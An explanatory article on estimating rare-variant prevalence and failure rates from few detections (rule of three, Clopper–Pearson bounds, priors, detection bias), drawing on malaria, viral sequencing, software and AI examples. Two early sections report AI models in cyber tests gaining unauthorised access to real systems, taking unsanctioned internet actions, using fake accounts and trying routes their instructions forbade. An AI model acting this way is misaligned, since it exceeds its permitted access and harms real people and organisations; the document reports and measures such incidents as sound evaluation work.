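# Estimating how common a rare variant or failure is from a few detections

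## Choosing the quantity to estimate

Health agencies, ecologists and AI developers often have to estimate how common a rare variant is after detecting it only a few times. A variant is a distinguishable type within a larger population, such as a drug-resistant strain among infections or one kind of failure among an AI model's outputs. The quantity they want is the variant's prevalence, which is its share of a defined population at a stated time. For AI outputs, this is usually called the failure rate. A few detections are not enough to determine prevalence, because many cases go undetected and investigators rarely know how many.

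Artemisinin-based drugs are the front-line treatment for malaria, and certain mutations in the *pfkelch13* gene make the parasite partially resistant to them. *Sampling for malaria molecular surveillance* (Mayor, Ishengoma and colleagues, 2023) works through the planning of a study that looks for one such mutation, R561H, in 161 samples. Suppose a programme carries out the study and finds the mutation in three samples (an invented figure), or 1.9%. Whether 1.9% of the country's infections carry the mutation depends on whose samples they were and what the laboratory could read in them.

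In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, described a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) from tests of its models' hacking skills. The search found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, but it missed a set of relevant transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, most of which showed no sign of internet access, and found no other incidents of similar severity. Dividing three incidents by 141,000 transcripts gives a rate of about 1 in 47,000, while dividing four by 481 million gives about 1 in 120 million. The rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, although the number of incidents is nearly the same. Neither rate describes what happens in users' conversations.

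### From a case to a detection

A detection is a case that someone has sampled, tested and recorded as the variant. To get that far it has to pass through several steps:

1. The case occurs. A person catches the resistant strain, or a model misbehaves.
2. It enters the sample. The patient visits a clinic that takes part in the survey, or the conversation falls within the logs that reviewers search.
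3. Someone tests it. A laboratory sequences the parasite, or a grader (a program, a language model or a person that labels outputs) reads the conversation.
4. The test picks it up.
5. Someone records it as this variant and not as something else.

The detection probability is the chance that a true case gets through everything from step 2 to step 5. It is the product of the chances at each step, each taken among the cases that passed the steps before. The basic identity follows:

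expected detections = population × prevalence × detection probability

or, in symbols, E = N × P × d. It covers true cases only; false alarms would come on top.

Wohl, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance*, wrote out such a chain for variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. In their model, the number of infections with a given variant that yield a positive sample good enough to sequence is

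H = N × P × φ × γ × (ψτₐ + (1 − ψ)τₛ)

where ψ is the share of the variant's infections that cause no symptoms, τₐ and τₛ are the chances that an infected person without or with symptoms gets a test, φ is the chance that the test comes back positive, and γ is the chance that the sample is of sufficient quality. The laboratory then sequences a fraction ρ of these samples and obtains a usable genome from a fraction ω.

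Suppose that 30% of infections cause no symptoms, that 5% of infected people without symptoms and 40% of those with symptoms get tested, and that the laboratory sequences one good sample in ten. For the other steps, suppose φ = 0.975, γ = 0.8 and ω = 0.8, the values Wohl and colleagues use to illustrate their method. The detection probability is then 0.295 × 0.975 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 0.018. About one infection in 54 is detected, so three detections suggest about 160 infections. Most infections go undetected because people never get tested or the laboratory never sequences their samples; the test itself misses very few.

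If the detection probability is unknown, the number of detections alone barely constrains the prevalence. In every row of the table, the population is 100,000 infections (or conversations) and the expected number of detections is three.

| Detection probability | True cases | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 300 | 0.3% |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 3% |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 30% |

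The calculation is simpler when investigators have examined a random sample of known size n. The chance that a case enters the sample is then n/N, so the population size N cancels, and expected detections are n × P × the chance that an examined case tests positive and reaches the record. Investigators can therefore learn something about a country from a survey of 161 people without counting the country's infections. But this works only if the sample is random. Mayor and colleagues point out that many malaria programmes have used whatever samples clinics and schools could supply, and such samples can misrepresent the population badly.

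### How far chance can move a small count

The identity gives an average, and actual counts scatter around it. If each of n independent samples has the same probability p of becoming a detection, the count follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k detections is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k samples out of n. For zero detections it shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ. With a prevalence of 1% and a perfect test, the 161 malaria samples would contain no R561H at all with probability 0.99¹⁶¹, about 20%, and exactly three copies with probability about 14%.

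When n is large and p is small, the Poisson distribution gives nearly the same answers and needs only the expected count λ, which is E in the identity. The probability of k detections is e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!. For the malaria study, λ is 1.61, and the chance of exactly three detections is again about 14%. The Poisson form is convenient when detections are reported but nobody has counted the opportunities. A programme that averages three detections will have none about 5% of the time and six or more about 8% of the time.

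A confidence interval works in the other direction, from the observed count to the values that could plausibly have produced it. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in at least 95% of repetitions. Three detections give a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 8.8 for the expected count (the formulas are covered with bounding rates). Often only the upper bound matters, which is the largest prevalence compatible with the data at the stated confidence. The interval for three detections covers a factor of about 14, whereas the rows of the table above cover a factor of 10,000. With counts this small, not knowing the detection probability can add far more uncertainty than chance does.

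Bayesian statistics also uses what investigators had reason to think about the prevalence before seeing the data. The prior is the probability distribution that expresses this, and the posterior is the distribution after the data are taken into account. Investigators calculate the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each candidate prevalence by the probability of the data at that prevalence, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

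Suppose the prevalence of R561H can only be 1% or 0.1%. Three copies in 161 samples are about 240 times as probable at 1% as at 0.1%. An investigator who had given the 1% figure a one in ten chance should now give it 96%, while one who had given it a one in a thousand chance should now give it only 19%. The prior still matters when there are few detections, so investigators need to justify it. Mayor and colleagues give a good reason for setting aside a prevalence of 20% for such a mutation: at that level, doctors would already have noticed treatments failing.

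### What to fix before counting

The decision that an estimate will inform should determine which population it covers. Mayor and colleagues advise that a programme that wants to know whether treatment still works should sample people ill with malaria, chiefly children. One that wants to know how much imported cases contribute to local transmission needs to consider all infections in the area, whatever the patient's age. The people a programme can reach may differ from the population it needs to study. For instance, pregnant women at their first antenatal visit are much easier to sample than people without symptoms in their homes. Similarly, an AI developer may want an estimate for all use of a model but be able to search only some of the logs.

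Next comes the unit. Ecologists who study parasites in wild primates usually work from droppings, and they can report either the share of animals infected or, if they cannot match droppings to animals, the share of droppings that test positive. Miller, Schneider‐Crease and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating infection prevalence*, show how far the two can drift apart. Let F be the share of an infected animal's samples that contain any trace of the parasite, and D the chance that the laboratory finds a trace that is there. The expected share of positive samples is P × F × D. If the ecologists take X samples from each animal and count it as infected when any one tests positive, the expected share of infected animals is

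P × (1 − (1 − FD)ˣ)

With a true prevalence of 40%, an FD of 0.5 and three samples per animal, the measured prevalence would be 20% by sample and 35% by animal. In 37 published entries that gave both figures for the same host and parasite, Miller and colleagues found means of 27.2% by sample and 44.5% by animal. The same problem arises with a model that misbehaves in one message of a long conversation. Its failure rate differs depending on whether it is counted per message, per conversation or per user, so a figure of "1%" is ambiguous unless the unit is given.

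The period matters because prevalence changes. Wohl and colleagues stress that a result holds for the day the samples were taken, though sequencing may follow weeks later. They also distinguish a one-off snapshot from continuing surveillance, where the useful target may be the time until a growing variant is first detected.

Even within one period, the frequency can vary with conditions. Antimalarial drugs in the blood temporarily change the mix of resistant and sensitive parasites, so Mayor and colleagues advise sampling before treatment, or long after people take preventive drugs. For an AI model, the conditions include the version, the instructions, the tools it can use and the safeguards around it.

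Last, there is the aim. A programme may want to detect whether the variant is present at all, to bound its rate, or to estimate the rate, and the cost varies enormously. For a 95% chance of at least one detection at a prevalence of 2%, Wohl and colleagues calculate a sample of 149:

n = log(1 − 0.95) / log(1 − 0.02)

Estimating the same 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 samples, by the standard formula n = z²P(1 − P)/e², with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence and e = 0.005 for the tolerated error. Bounding is the right aim when a decision depends on a threshold. For example, some malaria parasites lack the genes whose products the common rapid tests detect, and Mayor and colleagues give 5% as the prevalence above which a country should change its tests. A health ministry needs to know only whether the prevalence is above 5%.

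### The AI Security Institute's test of July 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates what advanced AI models can do. In July 2026 it gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. There were 122 runs (or rollouts), each a complete attempt by one model. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. AISI catalogued 19 such actions. The most serious attempts failed, and in a follow-up that October AISI (2026) reported no real-world harm.

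Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made 43 of the 122 runs and took 17 of the 19 actions, which fell in nine runs by the count in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made 35 runs and took the other two actions, both in a single run. These counts yield quite different rates:

| Quantity | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unsanctioned action, all models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
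| The same, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% |
| The same, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| The same, the five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| Unsanctioned actions, all models | 19 in 122 runs | 15.6 per 100 runs |
| Unsanctioned actions, Mythos 5 | 17 in 43 runs | 39.5 per 100 runs |

The pooled 8.2% depends on how AISI divided the runs among the models. If AISI had done twice as many Mythos 5 runs and the models had behaved the same way, it would have been 11.5%. One run can contribute several actions, so the figures for actions are not probabilities. AISI warns that the 19 actions "were not separate incidents" and traces most of them to one sustained line of activity by one agent.

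Even the runs were not independent, although the binomial distribution assumes that they are. One agent left accounts and material on a public site, and later agents found and used them. An interval that treated the 122 runs as independent would therefore probably be too narrow.

Then there are the conditions. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) puts the number of Mythos 5 runs with such a prompt at ten, and in seven of them the model tried a route that its instructions had ruled out. (These ten are not the ten runs with unsanctioned actions on the internet.)

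Anthropic also replayed the most serious episode from one chosen point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of those replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% is the chance that the model begins the attack once a run has reached that point, and few runs may get there.

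Estimating a deployment rate would require sampling from a different population, the tasks that users bring to a released model with its ordinary safeguards on. AISI says that the configurations it tested are not commercially available, and that it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in different contexts". Multiplying 8.2% or 20.9% by a number of user sessions would therefore not give a meaningful estimate. The test does show that the behaviour can occur.

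AISI also did not design the test to count such behaviour. Staff searched all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert reading, only after AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. That search probably caught most instances in those runs. AISI did not search earlier evaluations this way, and is now auditing them for comparable behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

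## Bounding a rate from zero or a few detections

Investigators who find no cases in many samples can estimate an upper limit on how common the variant is, but they cannot conclude that it is absent. The calculations below assume random, independent samples and a test that makes no errors. Real surveys and evaluations rarely meet these conditions, and later sections explain how to correct for this.

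### The rule of three

If the prevalence is P, n samples have a chance of (1 − P)ⁿ of containing no cases at all. This chance shrinks as P rises. The 95% upper bound is the prevalence at which it has fallen to 5%:

(1 − P)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives P = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At any higher prevalence, a sample of this size would contain no cases less than one time in 20.

Taking logarithms gives a simpler form. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small P the logarithm of 1 − P is very close to −P. So n × P is about 3, or

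P ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 10 samples it gives 30%, against an exact bound of 25.9%. With 30 samples the figures are 10% and 9.5%, and with 161 they are 1.86% and 1.84%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule for samples above 30. They want fellow surgeons to remember it when a journal reports a complication rate of zero, or when they have not yet had a disaster themselves. For a surgeon with 50 uneventful operations, the exact upper bound on the complication rate is 5.8%, or about one patient in 17.

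The interval that most introductory courses teach, the observed rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n), is useless here. When the observed rate is zero, the interval runs from zero to zero, however small the sample. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals when the number of observed events is small or zero* (1997) notes that the usual approximate methods cannot be applied to such data, and that clinical studies often give no interval.

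Suppose an AI developer runs 2,000 rollouts and sees no failures. The upper bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. At that rate, a million uses would produce 1,500 failures. To lower the bound to one failure per million uses, the developer would need about 3 million rollouts without a failure. Even then, the bound would hold only for uses that resemble the rollouts.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining bounds of this kind compounds their pessimism. Suppose that none of 300 patients has a stroke after an operation and none has a serious infection. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% for each complication, so adding the two gives 2% for a patient having at least one. But none of the 300 patients had either complication, so the rule also gives a bound of 1% for having at least one. It is better to define the combined event first and apply the rule once.

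### One, two or three detections

The same reasoning works when there are a few detections. If investigators find k cases, the upper bound is the prevalence at which the chance of finding k or fewer has fallen to 5%. Using the binomial distribution, they solve

Σ C(n, i) × Pⁱ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k

The solutions are known as Clopper–Pearson limits, and a spreadsheet can find them with its beta distribution function. When n is large and P is small, the Poisson distribution gives nearly the same answer from a simpler equation:

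e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + … + λᵏ/k!) = 0.05

Here λ is the expected number of detections, so dividing it by n gives the bound on the prevalence.

These equations give a one-sided upper bound, with a 5% chance allowed that it falls below the true prevalence. A two-sided 95% interval also has a lower limit and allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction, so its upper limit is higher than the one-sided bound.

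| Detections | One-sided 95% upper bound for λ | Two-sided 95% interval for λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 to 3.69 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 0.03 to 5.57 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 0.24 to 7.22 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 0.62 to 8.77 |

With zero detections, the lower limit is zero, so the interval can be wrong only if the true rate is above the upper limit. The usual "95%" interval therefore gives 97.5% confidence, according to GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero*, a guide to the company's statistics software. For 2,000 rollouts without a failure, one analyst may report an upper limit of 0.18% and another 0.15% only because the first uses 97.5% confidence and the second uses 95%.

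The choice between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval can affect a decision, such as whether gene deletions have passed the 5% threshold for changing a country's rapid malaria tests. If a survey found three deletions in 161 samples, the exact one-sided upper bound would be 4.7%, and the exact two-sided interval would run from 0.4% to 5.3%. A ministry that only wants to know whether the prevalence could be above 5% has good reason to use the one-sided bound, but it should decide this before seeing the data.

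A first detection changes the best estimate far more than it changes the bound. If one of the 2,000 rollouts fails, the observed rate rises from zero to 500 failures per million, while the one-sided bound rises from about 1,500 to 2,400 per million. Cook's *First time seeing a rare event* makes the same point with a Bayesian interval. After one event in N trials, the interval is roughly 0.1/N to 4.7/N, which is about 50% wider than the initial interval of 0 to 3/N.

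### How many samples it takes to find a case

Planners of a survey have the opposite problem. They choose a prevalence that would matter to them and ask how many samples would give a good chance of finding at least one case. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. Setting it equal to the target and solving for n gives

n = log(1 − target chance) / log(1 − prevalence)

and n is rounded up. For a prevalence of 1% and an 80% chance, this is log(0.2)/log(0.99) = 160.1, so the malaria study needs 161 samples. The 149 viral sequences that Wohl and colleagues calculate for a 95% chance at 2% come from the same formula.

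For rare variants, the formula for the required sample size reduces to a constant divided by the prevalence. The constant is 3 for a 95% chance of detection, 2.3 for 90% and 1.6 for 80%. Mayor and colleagues show that an 80% chance of finding a mutation takes 16 samples at a prevalence of 10%, but 1,609 at 0.1%. A survey of 50 samples would find a mutation with a prevalence of 1% just 39% of the time, and only testing the whole population would guarantee finding it.

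A survey of 161 samples has an 80% chance of finding a mutation present at a frequency of 1%. If it finds none, the 95% upper bound on the frequency is 1.8%, though people often misread such a result as ruling out 1%. Ruling out 1% with 95% confidence would take 299 samples with no detections, because it allows only a 5% chance of missing the mutation, whereas the survey's planners accepted a 20% chance.

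Mayor and colleagues suggest choosing the prevalence to plan for by asking what the health programme would do about it, since no formula can supply it. If a resistance mutation at 0.1% would not change which drugs doctors use, the survey need not be large enough to find it. When a programme cannot collect the required number of samples, they advise against using whatever samples are easy to get. The programme can instead survey a high-risk region, where it expects the mutation to be more common and so needs fewer samples, or run a pilot with a 70% chance of detection. It should also allow for losses. If the laboratory can read only 80% of samples, the programme has to collect 202 to end up with 161.

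Estimating a prevalence takes many more samples than detecting the variant. Finding at least one case of a variant at 10% takes 29 samples for a 95% chance. To measure that 10% to within a quarter of its value, so between 7.5% and 12.5%, Wohl and colleagues calculate a sample of 554. With the tolerated error written as a share r of the prevalence, the standard formula becomes

n = 1.96² × (1 − P) / (P × r²)

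For a rare variant and an r of one quarter, this is about 61/P, or roughly 20 times the 3/P needed for detection. Investigators therefore need to find about 60 cases. At a prevalence of 0.1%, they would have to examine about 61,000 samples, whereas 2,995 would give them a 95% chance of detecting the variant. Surveys designed for detection will usually find only a handful of cases, so their intervals will be wide.

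### The choice of prior after zero detections

A 95% upper bound of 0.15% does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.15%. Calculating that probability requires a prior, and with zero detections the result depends heavily on the choice of prior.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule of three widely known among doctors with a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of their examples concerns a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients (15 in 10,000). A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on its risk, which is 12 times the old agent's risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) used the same example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* to see what Bayesian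 methods would add.

The priors were beta distributions, a flexible family with two parameters, a and b. A Beta(a, b) prior is roughly equivalent to having already seen a cases among a + b patients. If n further patients include k cases, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). With no cases this becomes Beta(a, b + n), whose mean, a/(a + b + n), is also the probability that the next patient has a reaction.

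Several priors are in common use when people want to assume as little as possible:

- The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. It is also called the Bayes–Laplace prior.
- The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), comes from a general rule proposed by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, and gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 100%.
- The "neutral" prior, Beta(1/3, 1/3), is a proposal by Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*.
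- The Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), breaks down when there are no cases, because the posterior is then not a valid probability distribution.

Winkler and colleagues also built an informative prior, which uses what doctors already knew. They set its mean to the old agent's 0.15% and gave the new agent's risk a 95% chance of being below five times that figure. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) distribution fits both conditions. For 167 patients without a reaction, the priors give the following results. With these priors, the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the upper bound.

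| Prior | Posterior mean | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.59% | 1.8% |
| Jeffreys | 0.30% | 1.1% |
| Neutral | 0.20% | 0.9% |
| Informative | 0.022% | 0.11% |

The bounds differ by a factor of 16 although the data are identical. For the 2,000 rollouts without a failure, the uniform, Jeffreys and neutral priors give upper bounds of about 1,500, 960 and 740 failures per million uses.

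A run of n successes is almost equally likely under any failure rate well below 1/n. If the true failure rate is one in 20,000, the chance of 2,000 rollouts without a failure is 90%. If it is one in 2 million, the chance is 99.9%. Seeing no failures therefore hardly changes the relative probability of these two rates, which depends mostly on the prior. But a run of successes is strong evidence against rates well above 1/n. At 1%, the chance of no failures is about two in a billion, so almost any prior leads to the conclusion that the rate is lower.

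Statisticians disagree about which prior is defensible here. Geisser (1984), in *On Prior Distributions for Binary Trials*, argues for the uniform prior by reasoning from observable outcomes rather than the unobservable rate. This prior makes every possible number of cases in a planned series of trials equally likely beforehand. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, also favour it. They find that, among the common priors, only the uniform and Zellner's agree with the rule of three. They had earlier criticised priors with a parameter below 1, such as Jeffreys's, because they can influence the result too much.

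Kerman replies that the uniform prior also has too much influence. If investigators find one case in a large sample of size n, the uniform prior gives a 74% probability that the true rate is higher than the observed one, because it pulls the estimate towards 50%. He designed the neutral prior so that this probability would be close to half whenever there is at least one case. With zero cases, the neutral prior gives a 90% probability that the rate is below 1/n, and the uniform prior gives 63%. But he does not claim that the data favour his answer. He says that when there are no cases, all the evidence that the rate is above zero has to come from the prior, and the results are essentially arbitrary unless the prior contains real information.

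Winkler and colleagues conclude that investigators should base the prior on real information. The uniform, Jeffreys and neutral priors are symmetrical, so they all assign a 50% chance to the new contrast agent harming more than half of patients, which no radiologist would believe. When Winkler and colleagues kept the prior mean at 0.15% and varied the prior's strength from the equivalent of one patient to 5,000, the upper bound changed a good deal but never exceeded 0.4%.

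They also question whether a high bound is the cautious choice. One of them, Smith, had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder she tested positive for affects about one baby in 250,000. To find the probability that she had it, her parents needed the test's false-positive rate, but nobody had yet seen a false positive. The rule-of-three bound on that rate gives a probability of just under 2% that she was ill. An informative prior, which Smith and his colleagues chose after consulting medical experts, gives 5.3%. The supposedly conservative bound made the illness look less likely, so it could have led the parents to worry too little.

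But informative priors have problems too. Kerman tested a prior built much like the one for the contrast agent, using a clinical study in which two of 1,400 patients on a placebo had an adverse event. He set the prior's mean to that rate and its 95% point to five times the rate. Two quite different distributions meet these conditions, Beta(0.042, 29.38) and Beta(0.224, 156.4). For the 167 patients without a reaction, the first gives an upper bound of 0.11% and the second about 0.35%. An expert who supplied only a mean and a 95% point would not have chosen between them. Kerman also found that after another 1,400 patients with two events, the weaker prior still pulled the estimate below the observed rate, even though it was supposedly worth only about 29 patients.

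Kerman advises starting with a default prior and adding the results of earlier studies at less than full weight, because conditions may have changed. For example, suppose an earlier version of an AI model had no failures in 10,000 rollouts, and the new version has none in 2,000. With a uniform prior, the upper bound is 250 failures per million uses if the earlier results get full weight, and 1,000 if they get a tenth of it. The developer would have to explain why the earlier model is a good guide to the new one, and readers could disagree with the explanation while accepting the arithmetic. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) proposes asking experts whether particular priors, chosen because a decision depends on them, are plausible, which is easier than asking them to describe a whole distribution.

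The rule of three gives a bound with a known error rate without needing a prior, and it is a sensible way to report the data. Some statisticians think the problem has no satisfactory non-Bayesian answer, and *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies* (Semkow, 2023) concludes this about physics detectors that count rare events and record none. That seems too strong if only a bound is needed. Deciding whether to use a new drug or release a model requires more than the bound, and an informative prior is worth using for such decisions, provided that the investigators also publish the results under other reasonable priors.

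Priors also matter for predicting how many cases will turn up next. The rule of three puts a 95% upper limit of three on the expected number of cases in a second sample of the same size, but the actual number will vary around its expected value. Tuyl and colleagues show that it is therefore a mistake to read the rule as giving 95% confidence that the second sample will contain at most three cases. With a uniform prior and a large sample, the chance of at least m cases in the second sample is about (1/2)ᵐ. That gives a 94% chance of three or fewer and a 97% chance of four or fewer, so they propose a "rule of four" for this purpose. On this prior, a developer with 2,000 successful rollouts has about an even chance of at least one failure in the next 2,000.

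### Failure rates too low to test for

Demonstrating a very low failure rate takes many trials. By the rule of three, testers need about 3N trials without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most 1 in N. If one failure occurs, they need 4.74N trials in total.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing would take too long to prove software safe enough when lives depend on it. A common target for an aircraft's flight controls is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Supporting that figure would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, it would take 342 years.

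Butler and Finelli considered two ways around the problem. One is to use reliability growth models, which track how the time between failures lengthens as programmers fix faults and project the trend forward. They concluded that these models still require too much testing.

Alternatively, separate teams can write several versions of the program, so that the system fails only when the versions fail together. If two versions each fail on one input in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on one input in 10 billion. But programmers may make the same mistakes on the same difficult inputs. If just 1% of one version's failures coincide with a failure of the other, both will fail on one input in 10 million, which is 1,000 times as often. Engineers can check whether the failures are independent only by testing enough to observe joint failures or to show that they are extremely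 rare. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. A second version therefore reduces the testing needed only if engineers assume independence without testing it.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a Bayesian argument. If assessors start with a flat prior for the failure rate and the system runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). For s = t this is one half, the same as for the 2,000 rollouts. After 10,000 hours without a failure, assessors can be reasonably hopeful about the next 1,000 hours, but the chance of surviving another billion is about one in 100,000. Anyone who is confident in the billion hours must have had strong reasons before the test began. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*,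 Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that assessors can scientifically justify "relatively modest".

Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, thinks this pessimism can go too far. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. If they never try, they may miss opportunities to reduce risk, and following a standard will not make up for that. He accepts that measurement is unlikely to be practical in every case. His position is compatible with Butler and Finelli's argument, because the difficulty depends on the target failure rate. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 successful tests, which is realistic for many programs. For an AI model, 3 million short rollouts may also be feasible, and developers have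 more efficient ways of sampling rare failures than running the model on ordinary prompts.

To calculate how much test driving driverless cars would need, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started with the death rate on American roads, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if that rate were the same as the human one, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

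Commercial fleets have since grown far beyond a hundred test cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, passed 100 million miles in July 2025. Even 100 million miles without a death would give an upper bound of 3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. At 200 million miles the bound would be 1.5. With no deaths, bringing the bound down to the human rate would take 275 million miles. One fatal crash would raise that to 435 million, and two would raise it to 578 million. Leaving out crashes that another driver caused would be unfair, because the human rate includes them too.

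The same mileage is much more informative about common events. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles on comparable roads (an invented figure), and a driverless fleet has 50 in 100 million miles. The 95% interval for the fleet's expected number is 37 to 66, well below the 100 expected for human drivers. This would be good evidence of fewer injury crashes, but not direct proof of fewer deaths, since the crashes its software avoids may not be the ones that kill people.

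## Correcting for unrepresentative and clustered samples

The usual bounds and intervals assume that samples are representative and independent. A sample is unrepresentative if cases of the variant are more or less likely to enter it than the rest of the population. It is clustered if it consists of groups whose members resemble each other, such as patients at the same clinic. An unrepresentative sample biases the estimate, and clustering usually makes the interval too narrow.

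### The coefficient of detection

The chances at each step from infection to detection can differ between variants. A variant that makes people sicker sends more of them to get tested, and one that produces more virus gives the laboratory better samples. Wohl and colleagues combine these chances into a single number for each variant, the coefficient of detection:

C = φ × γ × (ψτₐ + (1 − ψ)τₛ)

As in the model described earlier, φ and γ account for the test and the quality of the sample, and the bracketed term is the chance that an infected person gets tested, averaged over asymptomatic and symptomatic infections. C is therefore the chance that an infection reaches the pool of samples the laboratory chooses from.

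Let C₁ be the coefficient for the variant of interest and C₂ the coefficient for all other infections. If the variant's true prevalence is P, the pool contains N × P × C₁ infections with the variant and N × (1 − P) × C₂ without it. Dividing the first number by the total gives the variant's share of the pool:

observed prevalence = P / (P + (C₂/C₁) × (1 − P))

The population size cancels, and only the ratio of the coefficients matters. If a country halves its testing of everyone, both coefficients halve and the variant's share of the pool stays the same. Investigators estimating a share can therefore ignore any step that affects all infections equally, but to estimate the number of infections they would need the absolute detection probability.

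Wohl and colleagues consider a variant that produces more virus than others. A test detects 97.5% of infections with the variant and 95% of other infections, and 80% of the variant's samples are good enough to sequence, compared with 60% of the others. C₂/C₁ is then (0.95 × 0.6)/(0.975 × 0.8), or 0.731. A variant with a true prevalence of 2% would make up 2.7% of the pool. For a 95% chance of finding it, the laboratory needs 109 usable sequences instead of 149. If 80% of sequencing attempts succeed, it has to select 137 samples.

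The same enrichment that makes the variant easier to find makes its prevalence look too high. To correct for this, investigators convert the observed share into odds (the share divided by one minus the share) and multiply by q = C₂/C₁:

P = q × observed odds / (1 + q × observed odds)

An observed share of 2.7% has odds of 0.0279. Multiplying by 0.731 gives 0.0204, which converts back to 2%.

The same formula can correct the limits of an interval. If the laboratory found this variant in three of 161 sequences, the observed prevalence would be 1.9%, with a 95% interval of 0.4% to 5.3%. The corrected estimate would be 1.4%, with an interval of 0.3% to 3.9%, if q is exactly right.

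### What happens when the ratio is wrong

The correction is easy to invert by mistake. *Estimating bias in observed variant prevalence*, the guide to the method's accompanying software, phylosamp, uses the ratio C₁/C₂, which is 1.368 in the example, but the correction formula multiplies the odds by the inverse, C₂/C₁. An analyst who multiplied the odds by 1.368 would turn the observed 2.7% into 3.7%, nearly double the true figure.

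For a rare variant, the corrected prevalence is roughly q times the observed prevalence, so a percentage error in q causes nearly the same percentage error in the estimate. Sequencing more samples from the same pool does not reduce this error.

Nobody has measured C₁/C₂ for a new variant, so investigators have to work with a plausible range. phylosamp's *Variant surveillance example* does this for a fictional pathogen. About 30% of current infections cause no symptoms, and planners allow for 25% to 45% in a future variant. They also allow for a test that detects slightly fewer infections, and for two levels of testing. C₁/C₂ then ranges from 0.779 to 1.059. With three detections in 161 sequences, the corrected prevalence would be between 1.8% and 2.4%, a much narrower range than the interval due to chance.

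The ratio can be far from one when the variant itself prompts people to report it. Suppose an AI developer reviews 1,000 conversations that users complained about, and 30 of them show a certain failure. If users are 20 times as likely to complain about a conversation with the failure as about one without it, the failure rate among all conversations is about 0.15%. The rate is about 0.6% if they are five times as likely to complain, and about 0.06% if they are 50 times as likely. Thirty detections would give a fairly narrow interval if the ratio were known, but this range of ratios makes the estimate vary by a factor of ten.

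A rough value of C₁/C₂ is sometimes good enough. In another example from Wohl and colleagues, 25% of infections with a severe variant cause no symptoms, compared with 40% of other infections. People with symptoms get tested 30% of the time, and people without symptoms 5% of the time. C₁/C₂ is then 1.19, so a true prevalence of 10% appears as 11.7%. Investigators who didn't know how often people without symptoms get tested could assume that they never do, which would give a ratio of 1.25, close to the true 1.19.

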